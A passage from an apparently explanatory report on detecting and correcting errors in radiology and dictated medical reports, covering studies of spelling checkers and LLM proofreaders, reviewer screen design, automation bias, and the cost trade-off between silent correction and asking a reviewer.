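Each share counts only the errors that survived the step before. For the first, Dashti and Dashti report a detection recall of 0.911 for real-word errors. Nobody has measured the other two for their system, so the 0.95 and 0.90 below are invented:

0.911 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.78

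Out of 1,000 real-word errors, a reviewer using the list of suggested corrections would fix about 779. The software would never flag 89 of the others. In 46 cases the list would lack the right word, and in 86 the reviewer would choose the wrong word or dismiss the flag. A reviewer who made no mistakes would fix about 865, or 911 if the list also always included the right word. Improving the list or the reviewer's training would not fix the remaining 89 errors, because the software does not flag them.

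The figure of 0.911 is an average. For the error in the testis report, the first factor is zero, so the product is zero no matter how good the list and the reviewer are. A department with many such errors would do much worse than average. If the software could never flag a fifth of the department's errors and flagged 0.911 of the rest, the share fixed would fall from 0.78 to 0.62.

The formula covers only corrections made through the list. A reviewer can also type a word that isn't on the list, or notice an unflagged error while reading the report.

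### Why flagging is the weak step

Flagging errors was already the weak step in spelling correction before LLMs existed. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014) tested a corrector on Wikipedia text in which each word had a 1-in-200 chance of being changed into another real word one edit away. The corrector used a trigram model, which scores a word by how well it fits in three-word sequences.

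When the model only had to choose between an original sentence and its altered version, it chose the original 94.9 percent of the time. In the other 5 percent, the wrong wording scored higher, as "mass" did. When the software had to find the errors itself, it detected 77 percent of them on an aggressive setting, but it also changed more than four correct words for every error it detected. On the most cautious setting, it detected only 41 percent and made about two false changes for every three errors detected. On either setting, it restored the right word in at least 93 percent of the errors it detected.

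Wilcox-O'Hearn explains the false changes with arithmetic. If one word in 20 has a similarly spelled alternative that fits better, and one word in 200 is wrong, an aggressive checker will raise about nine false alarms for every real error. By the higher of Dashti and Dashti's two counts, one word in 500 in the Tehran reports is a real-word error, which would mean about 25 false alarms for every real error. Masked models use more of the sentence than trigrams do and should perform better, but requiring stronger evidence to avoid false alarms still lowers the first factor in the formula.

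### Text-internal and source-dependent errors

A reader with medical knowledge can spot a text-internal error from the document alone, because two statements conflict or a claim makes no sense. Finding a source-dependent error requires comparing the text with its source.

In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) built a test that keeps each report unchanged and varies the image evidence beside it. A report that rules out atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) might appear once with evidence of atelectasis and once with evidence against it. A checker that reads only the report has to give the same answer both times, so it scores exactly 50 percent, however capable the model is.

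The same kind of slip can be text-internal in one report and source-dependent in another:

| Error | Text-internal version | Source-dependent version | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | The findings describe the right knee and the conclusion the left | The report says "left" throughout, but the fracture is on the right | The image |
| Wrong dose | Metoprolol 2,500 mg | Metoprolol 25 mg, where the doctor meant 50 mg | The dictation or the prescription |
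| Similar drug name | "Hydralazine", a blood pressure drug, "for itching" | "Hydralazine 25 mg" in a bare list, where the doctor meant hydroxyzine | The dictation or the medication record |
| Lost "no" | "Effusion" in the findings, "no effusion" in the conclusion | "Effusion" in the only sentence about it | The dictation or the image |
| Missing finding | A nodule in the findings that the conclusion leaves out | A nodule that the report never mentions | The image |

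The drug examples are hypothetical, but wrong doses like these have caused harm. Some patients take 80 units of insulin, so a reader who did not know the woman in the Alabama case might have had no reason to question the figure.

An inconsistency in a report can reveal an error without showing how to correct it. If a report has "right" in the findings and "left" in the conclusion, a reviewer knows that one of them is wrong but may need the image to find out which. Software that changes the conclusion to match the findings could leave both wrong and remove the only sign of the error.

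Older spelling tools also miss many errors that can be detected from the text. The Persian software only replaces words already on the page, so it cannot restore a missing "no". Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are three edits apart in English, so a tool with a two-edit limit would not suggest one as a correction for the other. Wilcox-O'Hearn's system replaced every number with a marker for how many digits it had, so it treated 25 mg and 50 mg as the same text.

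A single lost negation can also affect several findings. Cheng and colleagues give the phrase "no evidence of consolidation, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", in which one "no" rules out three conditions. Without the "no", the phrase means that all three are present, or at least that each is possible. A careful reader might wonder about the "or", but a spelling checker would not flag the phrase because every word is spelled correctly.

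### Real errors from Wenzhou

LLMs can look for contradictions across a whole report, so they should catch more of the errors that can be found from the text alone. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026), using mistakes that radiologists had made in routine work. They collected 4,480 reports with modification records, dated January 2023 to June 2024, from a hospital in Wenzhou.

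They then excluded every report with an error they could verify only by re-examining the image, along with controversial reports and those in which the radiologist had revised a misdiagnosis. This left 1,363 reports, about three in ten of the original set, with 1,551 errors. Not all the omitted reports contained source-dependent errors, but the exclusions removed the cases in which a text-only checker would be most likely to fail.

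The sample also includes only reports with a modification record, which means somebody changed them, usually after noticing a problem. If nobody had questioned the "mass" beside the testis, a study designed this way would not have included that report.

The researchers gave eight LLMs detailed instructions, including the types of error to look for, worked examples and an order to check the report sentence by sentence. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, found the most errors in the main test of 1,263 reports, and GPT-4, from 2023, found the fewest:

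| Error type | Number of errors | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 552 | 64% | 84% | 89% |
| Addition | 183 | 52% | 78% | 81% |
| Semantic error | 339 | 56% | 81% | 86% |
| Wrong location | 202 | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| Other | 155 | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| All | 1,431 | 65% | 85% | 89% |

All three models performed worst on additions, meaning text that should not be there. Zhou, Wei and colleagues mention that the LLMs still missed errors such as normal template text left in a report. For instance, a stock sentence describing a normal gallbladder reads naturally even if the patient has had their gallbladder removed.

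DeepSeek-R1's score may be somewhat too high. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, and the researchers then used LLMs, including DeepSeek-R1, to look for any the radiologist had missed. A senior radiologist made the final decision on each one. But an error that both the junior radiologist and the LLMs overlooked could easily have stayed off the list, and missing it would then not have lowered the model's score.

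On a separate set of 100 faulty and 100 error-free reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 100 of 120 errors (83 percent) and had a false-positive rate of 3 percent. Junior radiologists found an average of 80 percent of the errors, senior radiologists 78 percent, doctors from other specialties 66 percent, and readers who were not doctors 38 percent. The model found only 10 of the 19 addition errors, while the best radiologists found 17.

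A senior radiologist judged 95 percent of DeepSeek-R1's proposed corrections to be right. If that rate applies to the same 120 errors, the product of the first two factors in the formula is 0.83 × 0.95, or about 0.79. The model would have found and proposed the right correction for about four in five errors, before accounting for any good suggestions that reviewers reject.

### Planted errors and impossible findings

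Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) reported much weaker results in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. They translated 256 real CT, MRI and X-ray reports from German into English. They then made four copies of each report and planted one error of a different type in each copy, for a total of 1,024 faulty reports. They gave both models a plain instruction with no examples or medical background.

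GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, recognised that a report contained an error in 66.5 percent of cases. Llama 3.3, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, did so in 54.0 percent. Combining the results for the three kinds of scan gives these detection rates:

| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomical location | A lesion in the left frontal lobe instead of the right | 68% | 52% |
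| Physiologically impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Diagnostic inconsistency | "Progressive" cancer in place of "stable" | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | An urgent scan after a normal chest X-ray | 78% | 66% |

The low scores for impossible findings are notable because these errors can be detected without the image. Calcifications consist of calcium salts, so a radiologist would see at once that "metal calcifications" is wrong. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues conclude that current LLMs have a fundamental gap between linguistic competence and medical reasoning. However, they tested only two models from one period, each once with a single plain prompt, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also caution that newer models, or the same ones with better instructions, may do better.

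The wrong-location category is harder to interpret because some of its errors cannot be found from the text. If a report places a brain lesion on the left instead of the right and does not mention the side anywhere else, the model has no way to find the mistake. Two radiologists checked that the planted errors were plausible and could have clinical consequences, but the researchers did not measure how many of them human readers could find from the text alone.

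The researchers also could not measure a false-alarm rate, because they ran the models only on reports with planted errors. A model that answered "error" every time would have had a detection rate of 100 percent. The detection rates therefore cannot show how useful either model would be in a department where most reports are correct.

### What better models can fix

Training can stop software from missing many of the errors that are detectable from the text alone. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) worked with 30,633 cancer scan reports from Oxford in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*. They planted errors only in the conclusions, so that a checker could detect every error by comparing a report's conclusion with its findings. Their test included 3,000 original reports and 8,500 altered versions.

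Llama 3.3 did best of the three general-purpose LLMs that Warr and colleagues tried. With the most effective prompt, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent, which weights faulty and correct reports equally, and wrongly flagged 14.2 percent of the correct reports. A model with only 15 million parameters, trained on the hospital's own reports, reached 94.4 percent and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent. Llama 3.3 also reached 94.4 percent once it was trained for the task, so its earlier failures came from a lack of suitable training rather than a fixed limit of the model.

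Newer general-purpose models can also do well without such training. Qwen3 did so in the Kunming study by Wang and colleagues, which counted only errors visible in the text. As models improve, the software should therefore miss fewer impossible findings, contradictions and conclusions that omit a reported finding.

Dashti and Dashti quote only one sentence of the radiology report, so it is unclear whether the testis error could be detected from the text. Their software processes one sentence at a time, but an LLM given the whole report might flag the "mass" if a hernia was mentioned elsewhere. If this sentence was the only evidence, no text-only model could detect that the radiologist had seen intestine.

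### Giving the software access to the source

Detecting source-dependent errors requires more information, some of which is easy to supply. For example, the order for an X-ray already states which side the doctor wanted examined. Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the body parts and sides from each report, then used fixed rules to compare them with the order. On real reports, this combination found the same share of wrong-side errors as GPT-4o alone, but about 70 percent of its flags were correct, up from 22 percent.

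The software can catch only some wrong-side errors by comparing the report with the doctor's order. If the doctor ordered an X-ray of the left shoulder, a report of a right collarbone fracture must be a mistake. But a chest X-ray shows both collarbones, so the order can't show whether the radiologist named the wrong side. To catch that error, the software would have to examine the image.

Evidence on how much image access adds is limited. According to a review, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Kathait and colleagues tested an AI checker on 898 reports that a commercial text tool had flagged for possible wrong-side errors. The checker was 97.4 percent accurate using text queries and 98.3 percent accurate when it could also query the image, a difference of about eight reports. But the test left out reports that the text tool had not flagged, where image access might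 matter most.

In RAD-LINTER, a checker developed by Cheng and colleagues, an image classifier scores a chest X-ray for nine conditions, and a small language model then compares the scores with the report. In the test that limits any text-only checker to 50 percent, RAD-LINTER classified 98.5 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5 percent for a set of keyword rules that used the same scores. Before it was trained for the task, the same language model stayed near 50 percent even with access to the scores.

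These results measure agreement between a report and the classifier's scores. Cheng and colleagues paired reports with scores from other patients and generated the reference answers automatically, so the test does not show how many real reporting errors the system would catch. The classifier can also be wrong about the image. A flag means that the report conflicts with the classifier's scores, and the reviewer has to look at the X-ray to find out which is right.

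## Showing the candidates to a reviewer

Dashti and Dashti propose showing candidates and context scores to a human expert, but they do not specify how many candidates to list, whether the software should select one in advance, or whether the expert could replay the dictation. Their "intrarectal" example leaves the number unclear, because its table is titled "top five" candidates but lists only two.

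The way candidates are shown can affect how often a reviewer picks the right word from a list, and how often they notice that the right word isn't there. Most of the evidence comes from outside medical text correction, mainly general dictation software, drug-ordering menus and experiments on diagnosis.

### The suspect word and the option to keep it

If a screen shows only "intrarectal" and "intraductal", the reviewer can compare only the spellings. The full sentence shows that the word describes a mass on the left side, and the sentence before it may mention the breast, which would make "intrarectal" very unlikely. The surrounding text helps less when the wrong word fits it well, as "mass" did beside the testis.

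The reviewer also needs an easy way to keep the typed word, because some flags are false alarms. In Dashti and Dashti's example, the typed word is on the list, and its low score would make it look like an obvious mistake even if the radiologist had said it. A separate "keep as typed" button without a score avoids this comparison. It also makes the decision clear, whereas closing the window could mean that the reviewer rejected the flag or put it off.

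### The order and length of the list

Software normally puts the highest-scoring candidate first, which saves reading time when that candidate is right. But a reviewer who always takes the first candidate produces the same text as silent correction, with an extra click each time.

Children generally select a spellchecker's first suggestion rather than the one that matches what they meant, according to *Guiding the selection of child spellchecker suggestions using audio and visual cues*. The researchers tested whether spoken words and pictures would help 191 children aged 6 to 12 choose better. MacArthur (1996), however, found in *Spelling Checkers and Students with Learning Disabilities* that students usually chose the correct word from the suggestions. The 82 students, in grades 5 to 7, corrected 37 percent of their errors with a spelling checker and 9 percent without one.

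Neither group is much like medical typists, who spell well but work quickly. Researchers would have to show typists the same candidates in different orders to measure the effect of position itself.

A longer list is more likely to include the right word but takes longer to read. The Persian software has a fixed limit of ten candidates, but the length can also vary. In *Choosing useful word alternates for automatic speech recognition correction interfaces*, Harwath, Gruenstein and McGraw (2014) estimated how likely each alternative was to be a useful correction and used the estimates to shorten the lists significantly. Dropping improbable words may remove the correct one when a record describes an unusual finding.

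### Lists in dictation software

Dictation software has offered lists of alternatives for decades. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, had 12 people who were new to speech recognition dictate a paragraph of about 90 words from a western novel. Each person did this four times, using a different correction method each time. With a list of alternatives, they could fix only 38 percent of the errors and had to use an on-screen keyboard for the rest. Correcting a paragraph took 403 seconds on average with the list and 314 seconds with the on-screen keyboard alone, although the difference was not statistically reliable.

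The participants clicked the keys of that keyboard with a mouse. Medical typists use a physical keyboard and type for a living, so when they know the right word, retyping it is probably faster than reading a list. A list is more useful to someone who has not worked out the right word, but that person is also more likely to choose wrongly.

Larson and Mowatt then watched six people dictate property descriptions and correct them by whatever method they liked. The participants tried the list first for 205 of 490 substituted words, and it worked for 90. The other 115 attempts all failed because the right word was not on the list. The participants were copying a written text, so they always knew what the word should be. A reviewer who has not heard the dictation may not realise that the right word is missing, and may settle for the closest candidate.

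When the list failed, the participants nearly always said the word again. This was easy because speaking while the list was open closed it and replaced the word. A correction screen for typists could do the same with a text box at the bottom of the list, so that "none of these" and free typing become one step. The software should then check the new word too, in case it is mistyped. Pharmacies face a similar risk. *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions* points out that staff who enter a prescription by hand can bypass the features that help identify the right product.

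The speech software also left out 33 words and added 56 that nobody had said. Together these made up 15 percent of the 589 errors, and the participants fixed them by dictating or deleting words rather than using the list.

The number of steps also matters. In an earlier study that Larson and Mowatt cite, people used the list for only 8 percent of corrections. Opening it and choosing a word took three steps, and the list was sometimes empty. In the redesigned software, doing this took two steps, and people tried the list first for 42 percent of the substituted words. The two studies used different software and the later one had only six participants, so the saved step may not explain the whole increase.

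### Slips on drug menus

Doctors who order drugs from a menu usually know which drug they want but can still click the wrong one. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 of 23 interviewees mentioned wrong choices from drop-down lists, such as picking the drug just above or below the intended one even though it treated something entirely different.

Pharmacy staff interviewed for *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* described doctors ordering the drug next to the intended one on the menu. In one case, a doctor ordered methotrexate, which treats cancer and autoimmune disease, instead of methotrimeprazine, an antipsychotic. The staff thought this mistake was very unlikely with a handwritten prescription. The researchers could not tell from the records alone whether a doctor had selected the wrong drug by accident while scrolling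 or had not known which one was right.

Neither study measured how often people pick the wrong item. According to *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, wrong-drug errors of all kinds occur in at least one in a thousand prescriptions.

Alphabetical order puts similar names together on a drug menu. A list built by edit distance contains only similar words, so a slip of the mouse will often leave another plausible word in the report. Emphasising the letters that differ, as in "hydrOXYzine" and "hydrALAzine", has had mixed success in laboratory experiments, and *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* notes that there was no published evidence of its effect in practice. Persian has no capital letters, so the Tehran software would need colour or bold type instead. The screen could also show the corrected sentence after each click, with an undo button, to give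 the reviewer another chance to notice a slip.

Preselecting a candidate makes slips even easier, because a reviewer who presses Enter just to close the window changes the text. Some drug-ordering systems fill in a standard dose when the doctor picks a drug. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* describes doctors then accepting orders they did not intend. One interviewee guessed that 30 to 40 percent of pharmacists' messages were about doses that differed from the system's standard.

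An interviewee in the same study thought that standard doses were least useful when a doctor was recording what a patient already took, because the entry should be specific to that patient. Similarly, a corrected report should contain what the radiologist said, even if it differs from what radiologists usually say.

### Scores and highlighted words

Showing a confidence score, which is meant to make reviewers more careful when the software is unsure, did not significantly improve people's choices in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Online participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, choosing from lists of about ten. Some saw only a simulated AI's advice, which was wrong in a quarter of cases, while others also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. The analysis covered 199 people, who were not experts and were not responsible for patients.

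Marking the candidates that score above a cut-off can influence reviewers more than the scores themselves. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each read 40 X-rays with AI help. The screen showed a confidence score for each of 33 possible findings, with a red triangle beside any that scored 60 percent or more. The 11 radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48 percent of the findings that scored 60 to 65 percent, but only 20 percent of those that scored 55 to 59 percent.

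The triangle explains only part of that difference. The other eight radiologists made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and rarely changed it afterwards. They reported 40 and 25 percent, so their 15-point gap must come mostly from the X-rays themselves. The gap was 28 points for those who saw the triangles from the start, so the triangles probably added about 13 points. A correction screen that coloured every candidate scoring above 0.6 green might have a similar effect, even though scores of 0.59 and 0.61 mean almost the same thing.

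Software can also use scores to highlight words that may be wrong. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested this with nine speech recognition systems on general recordings in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Even with the best cut-off for each transcript, the systems highlighted only 36 to 64 percent of the wrong words on average, and 41 to 55 percent of the highlighted words were wrong. For every 100 wrong words from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, the software would highlight about 54, along with nearly 60 correct words. Words the software leaves out have no score, so it could not have highlighted the missing "PRN" in the oxycodone order.

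Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts each while listening to the recordings. Their corrections lowered the error rate by 47 percent without highlighting, 48 percent with moderate highlighting and 45 percent with heavy highlighting. These differences were not statistically significant. With moderate highlighting, people were more likely to change a highlighted error than an unhighlighted one. Since the overall result did not improve, the highlighting may have drawn their attention away from other errors. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating.

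The participants could not replay the audio. A typist who can replay a highlighted word can check it, so highlighting might work better in a hospital. Better detection would also help, and some of the error-finding tools tested on radiology reports flag far fewer correct passages.

### Links to the dictation, the image or the earlier note

A link from the suspect word to the dictation lets a typist check the word instead of guessing. The software can start playback a few seconds before the word, so the typist doesn't have to search the recording. It can also play the suspect word differently from the rest. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) suggests that this can help people notice errors by ear, though the participants encountered too few errors for a detailed analysis. The researchers also propose repeating a suspect word, but did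 not test that.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes software that interrupts dictation to ask the speaker about a doubtful passage, then gives the answer and the surrounding words to a language model. A radiologist still remembers the wording at that moment, but has to stop dictating to answer.

Each sentence of an AI scribe's draft note could link to the matching moment in the consultation recording. Summaries of older notes need links too. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries. In one summary, a patient's narrowed heart valve was listed as "moderate", but in the cardiology note it was "severe". Kahl and colleagues suggest that physicians may need access to the source data to verify summaries. A link beside "moderate" would take the physician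 to the cardiology note. But the physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and false information only five times, and a summary has no sentence to attach a link to where information is missing.

Reviewers may not bother to click a link, so it may be better to show the source on the screen from the start. Similarly, hospitals have displayed patients' photographs to stop doctors from entering orders for the wrong patient. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer such errors when a photograph was shown. The photographs took none of the doctors' time. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) studied a children's hospital system in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*. They found that photographs were associated with 40 percent lower odds that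 a doctor would cancel an order and re-enter it, which is a common sign of this mistake. Both studies were observational, and a doctor can recognise a face much faster than a radiologist can check an ultrasound image.

### Asking for a judgement first

A screen can also hide the candidates until the reviewer has decided what the word should be. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts quick, automatic judgements. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

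The meal experiment in *To Trust or to Think* included three such designs. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, click to reveal it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 48 percent of the time with these designs, compared with 64 percent when the advice appeared at once. They chose the right ingredient in 27 percent of these cases with the forcing designs and 8 percent with immediate advice, but people with no AI help did so in 49 percent. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference. People rated them more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale.

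*Who Goes First?* also shows why the overall gain can be small. On the findings where radiologists were most likely to agree, those who made their own diagnosis first were right more often than those who didn't when the AI was wrong (66 percent versus 62 percent), but slightly less often when the AI was right (94 percent versus 96 percent). They spent no more time on the X-rays, but found the AI less useful.

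Two experiments with doctors found no overall benefit from having them answer before seeing the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. Half had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The group's initial answers had not become less accurate during the experiment, so the problem was that they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

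Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who worked alone first scored 82 percent, which was not a significant difference. The group that saw the AI's opinion first took 631 seconds per case, and the other group took 688. That difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Nearly everyone in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work.

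Deciding on one word is much quicker than making a diagnosis, so these times do not apply directly. But a 30-second wait at each of ten flags would add five minutes to a report. In a lighter version, the typist would replay the passage and type the word they hear. If that word matched a candidate, the software could accept it without opening the list.

### Two screens for "intraductal"

None of these experiments compared ranked lists, single suggestions and silent correction among clinicians or medical typists, so the evidence for any particular screen design is indirect. The two designs below, which could run on the same software, apply this evidence to the sentence "An intrarectal mass was seen on the left side."

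| Part of the screen | Version that invites a quick click | Version that leads to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Only the suspect word, in a window that covers the report | The whole sentence and the one before it, with "intrarectal" marked |
| Candidates | "Change to intraductal?" | "Intraductal" and any other close candidates, with the differing letters in bold |
| Score | 63%, in green | None until the typist has chosen |
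| Preselected choice | "Change", so pressing Enter accepts it | None |
| Keeping the word | A small cross in the corner | A "keep as typed" button as large as the candidates |
| Other words | Not available until the window closes | A text box below the list |
| Source | None | A button that plays the dictation from three seconds before the word |
| If the typist is unsure | No option | "Ask the radiologist", with a link to the image |

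With the first version, a busy typist presses Enter and the report then has the correct word, "intraductal". But if the radiologist had said "intrarectal", the screen would show the same suggestion and the same 63 percent, and the typist would press the same key and put an error into a correct report.

With the second version, the typist plays the recording and hears which word the radiologist used. This might take ten seconds instead of one. It works for both "intraductal" and "intrarectal", if the recording is clear and the typist listens to it. If the radiologist misspoke, the typist would have to notice that something was odd and send the question back to the radiologist, who could then open the image and see where the mass was.

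## When to correct silently, when to ask and when to say nothing

Replaying the dictation might take a typist ten seconds, which is worthwhile to get a drug name right but not to confirm that "lugns" should be "lungs". Asking about every correction wastes the reviewer's time, but if the software never asks, it will sometimes put a wrong word into a report without anyone noticing.

### Comparing the costs

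Let p be the calibrated chance that the top candidate is right, L the harm of a wrong change, a the harm of interrupting the reviewer, and r the chance that the reviewer chooses wrongly. Silent correction causes an average harm of (1 − p)L, because the software makes a wrong change whenever its top candidate is wrong. Asking causes an average harm of a + rL, because it always interrupts the reviewer, who sometimes chooses wrongly.

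These invented examples all use p = 0.98 and a = 2:

| Harm of a wrong change (L) | Chance of reviewer error (r) | Cost of silent correction | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 22 |

When r is 0.01, asking is better than silent correction if L is above 200, worse if L is below 200, and equally good at 200.

In the last row, the reviewer accepts every suggestion and is therefore wrong exactly as often as the software, so r equals 1 − p, or 0.02. A reviewer who catches half of the software's wrong suggestions and never rejects a right one has an r of 0.01.

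Software that finds a doubtful word can correct it silently, ask the user about it or leave it alone. Horvitz worked out this three-way choice at Microsoft in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this help. It did nothing if the likelihood was below one threshold, opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between.

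The same reasoning gives two thresholds for text correction. If the top candidate is right, the word on the page is wrong, so leaving it there costs about pL. (This assumes that a missed error does as much harm as a wrong change.) The software should leave the word alone if p is below r + a/L, correct it silently if p is above 1 − r − a/L, and otherwise ask. With a = 2 and r = 0.01, the thresholds are:

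| Harm (L) | Say nothing if p is below | Correct silently if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.988 |

The more harm a mistake could do, the wider the range of probabilities over which asking is worthwhile. When L is 1,000, even a suggestion with a 2 percent chance of being right is worth asking about.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies only to words that the software has flagged. It did not flag "mass" in the Tehran report, where the word should have been "intestine", so the report would have gone out unchanged whatever values the hospital had chosen.

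The rule also uses a single number for L, though a wrong silent change can do more harm than the typing slip it replaced because it is harder to notice. The reviewer loses the time but the patient suffers the harm, so a hospital that sets L too low saves staff time by putting patients at greater risk.

The values of a and r are not fixed either. A reviewer who has just dismissed nine false alarms will probably look less closely at the tenth flag. The number of false alarms for each real error depends heavily on how rare errors are.

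### Why rare errors mean more false alarms

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.99, meaning that it correctly passes 99 percent of error-free reports. Its positive predictive value is

sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of reports that contain an error. For 100,000 reports, the results are:

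| | 4.6% of reports contain an error | 0.5% of reports contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 4,600 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 4,554 | 495 |
| False alarms | 954 | 995 |
| Positive predictive value | 83% | 33% |

The tool raises about a thousand false alarms either way. In the second hospital, far fewer real errors offset them.

The 4.6 percent comes from the Kunming study by Wang and colleagues, who reported a positive predictive value of 0.90 instead of 0.83. Rounding can explain the difference. A positive predictive value of 0.90 implies a specificity of about 0.9947, which rounds to 0.99 but produces only about half as many false alarms as a specificity of exactly 0.99. A hospital comparing tools would learn more from false alarms per 1,000 reports than from a specificity rounded to two decimals.

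Older models raised many more false alarms. *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 10,000 unaltered head CT reports that physicians had deemed error-free. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, GPT-4 found 96 errors with a positive predictive value of 0.05, or about 19 false alarms for each real error. The researchers considered 14 percent of the false alarms potentially useful.

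Tests with planted errors can hide how often a tool's alarms would be false in practice. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, planted 397 errors in 100 reports and left only 20 reports unchanged. Four LLMs checked those 20 and raised one false alarm between them, a rate of 1.25 percent. If only 0.5 percent of reports contained an error, fewer than 30 percent of the reports flagged by a tool with this rate would contain one, even if the tool found every error. Salam and colleagues also did not count suggested improvements, such as giving a kidney stone's size in centimetres instead of millimetres, as false alarms, though a reviewer would still have to read them.

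False alarms also lower p. In the Wenzhou study by Zhou and colleagues, correction accuracy was 95 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 91 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these figures cover only errors that the models had correctly detected. If nine in ten flags mark real errors and 95 percent of the corrections to those errors are right, p is about 0.86. If only one flag in three marks a real error, p falls to about 0.32, and silent correction would make about two wrong changes for every right one.

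### Checking a report in three passes

One way to reduce false alarms is to have the software check its own flags before a person sees them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, split the work into three passes:

1. A small, cheap model, GPT-4.1-nano, keeps the findings and the impression, merges in any later additions and removes headers, clinical history and technical notes.
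2. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, lists possible errors.
3. The same model rechecks each possible error against the full report and drops those that are acceptable in routine practice.

A reviewer then sees the flagged report beside the suspected error and the model's reason, and accepts or rejects the flag with one click.

The researchers compared this with two simpler versions on 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of American hospital records. In the one-pass version, o3 did everything in a single prompt. The two-pass version cleaned the report first, then detected and checked errors together. The journal version of the study, *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026), reports these results:

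| | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a real error found | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| False alarms | 179 | 151 | 74 |
| Positive predictive value | 6.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Model cost per 1,000 reports | $9.72 | $6.85 | $5.57 |

Cleaning the report removed false alarms caused by headers, such as when the model flagged two legitimate comparison dates as a contradiction. The final check removed others that came from reading words too literally. One report described the liver's overall shape as normal and then listed lesions within it, which is consistent.

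Reviewers' time costs far more than the models do. Kim and colleagues value a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each flag takes a minute to review, the total cost per 1,000 reports falls from about $920 with one pass to $423 with three, or from about $77 to about $30 for each faulty report found. The 2025 preprint used a flat $3 per review, which gave totals of $585.66 and $269.52.

The real saving may be smaller, because the remaining flags are harder to judge. In a sample of 30 false alarms from the three-pass version, 16 were about acceptable wording and 13 were about discrepancies that the text did not support. Replacing o3 with the smaller o4-mini also lowered the positive predictive value to 8.1 percent, about the same as for two passes with o3.

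Kim and colleagues counted flags on typing errors as false alarms, so the tool may be more useful than its score suggests. One flagged header said "chest removal" where the writer meant chest tube removal. This counted as a false alarm, although many hospitals would want to fix the mistake. The reviewers read only the flagged reports, so it's unknown how many errors all three versions missed.

### What false alarms do to attention

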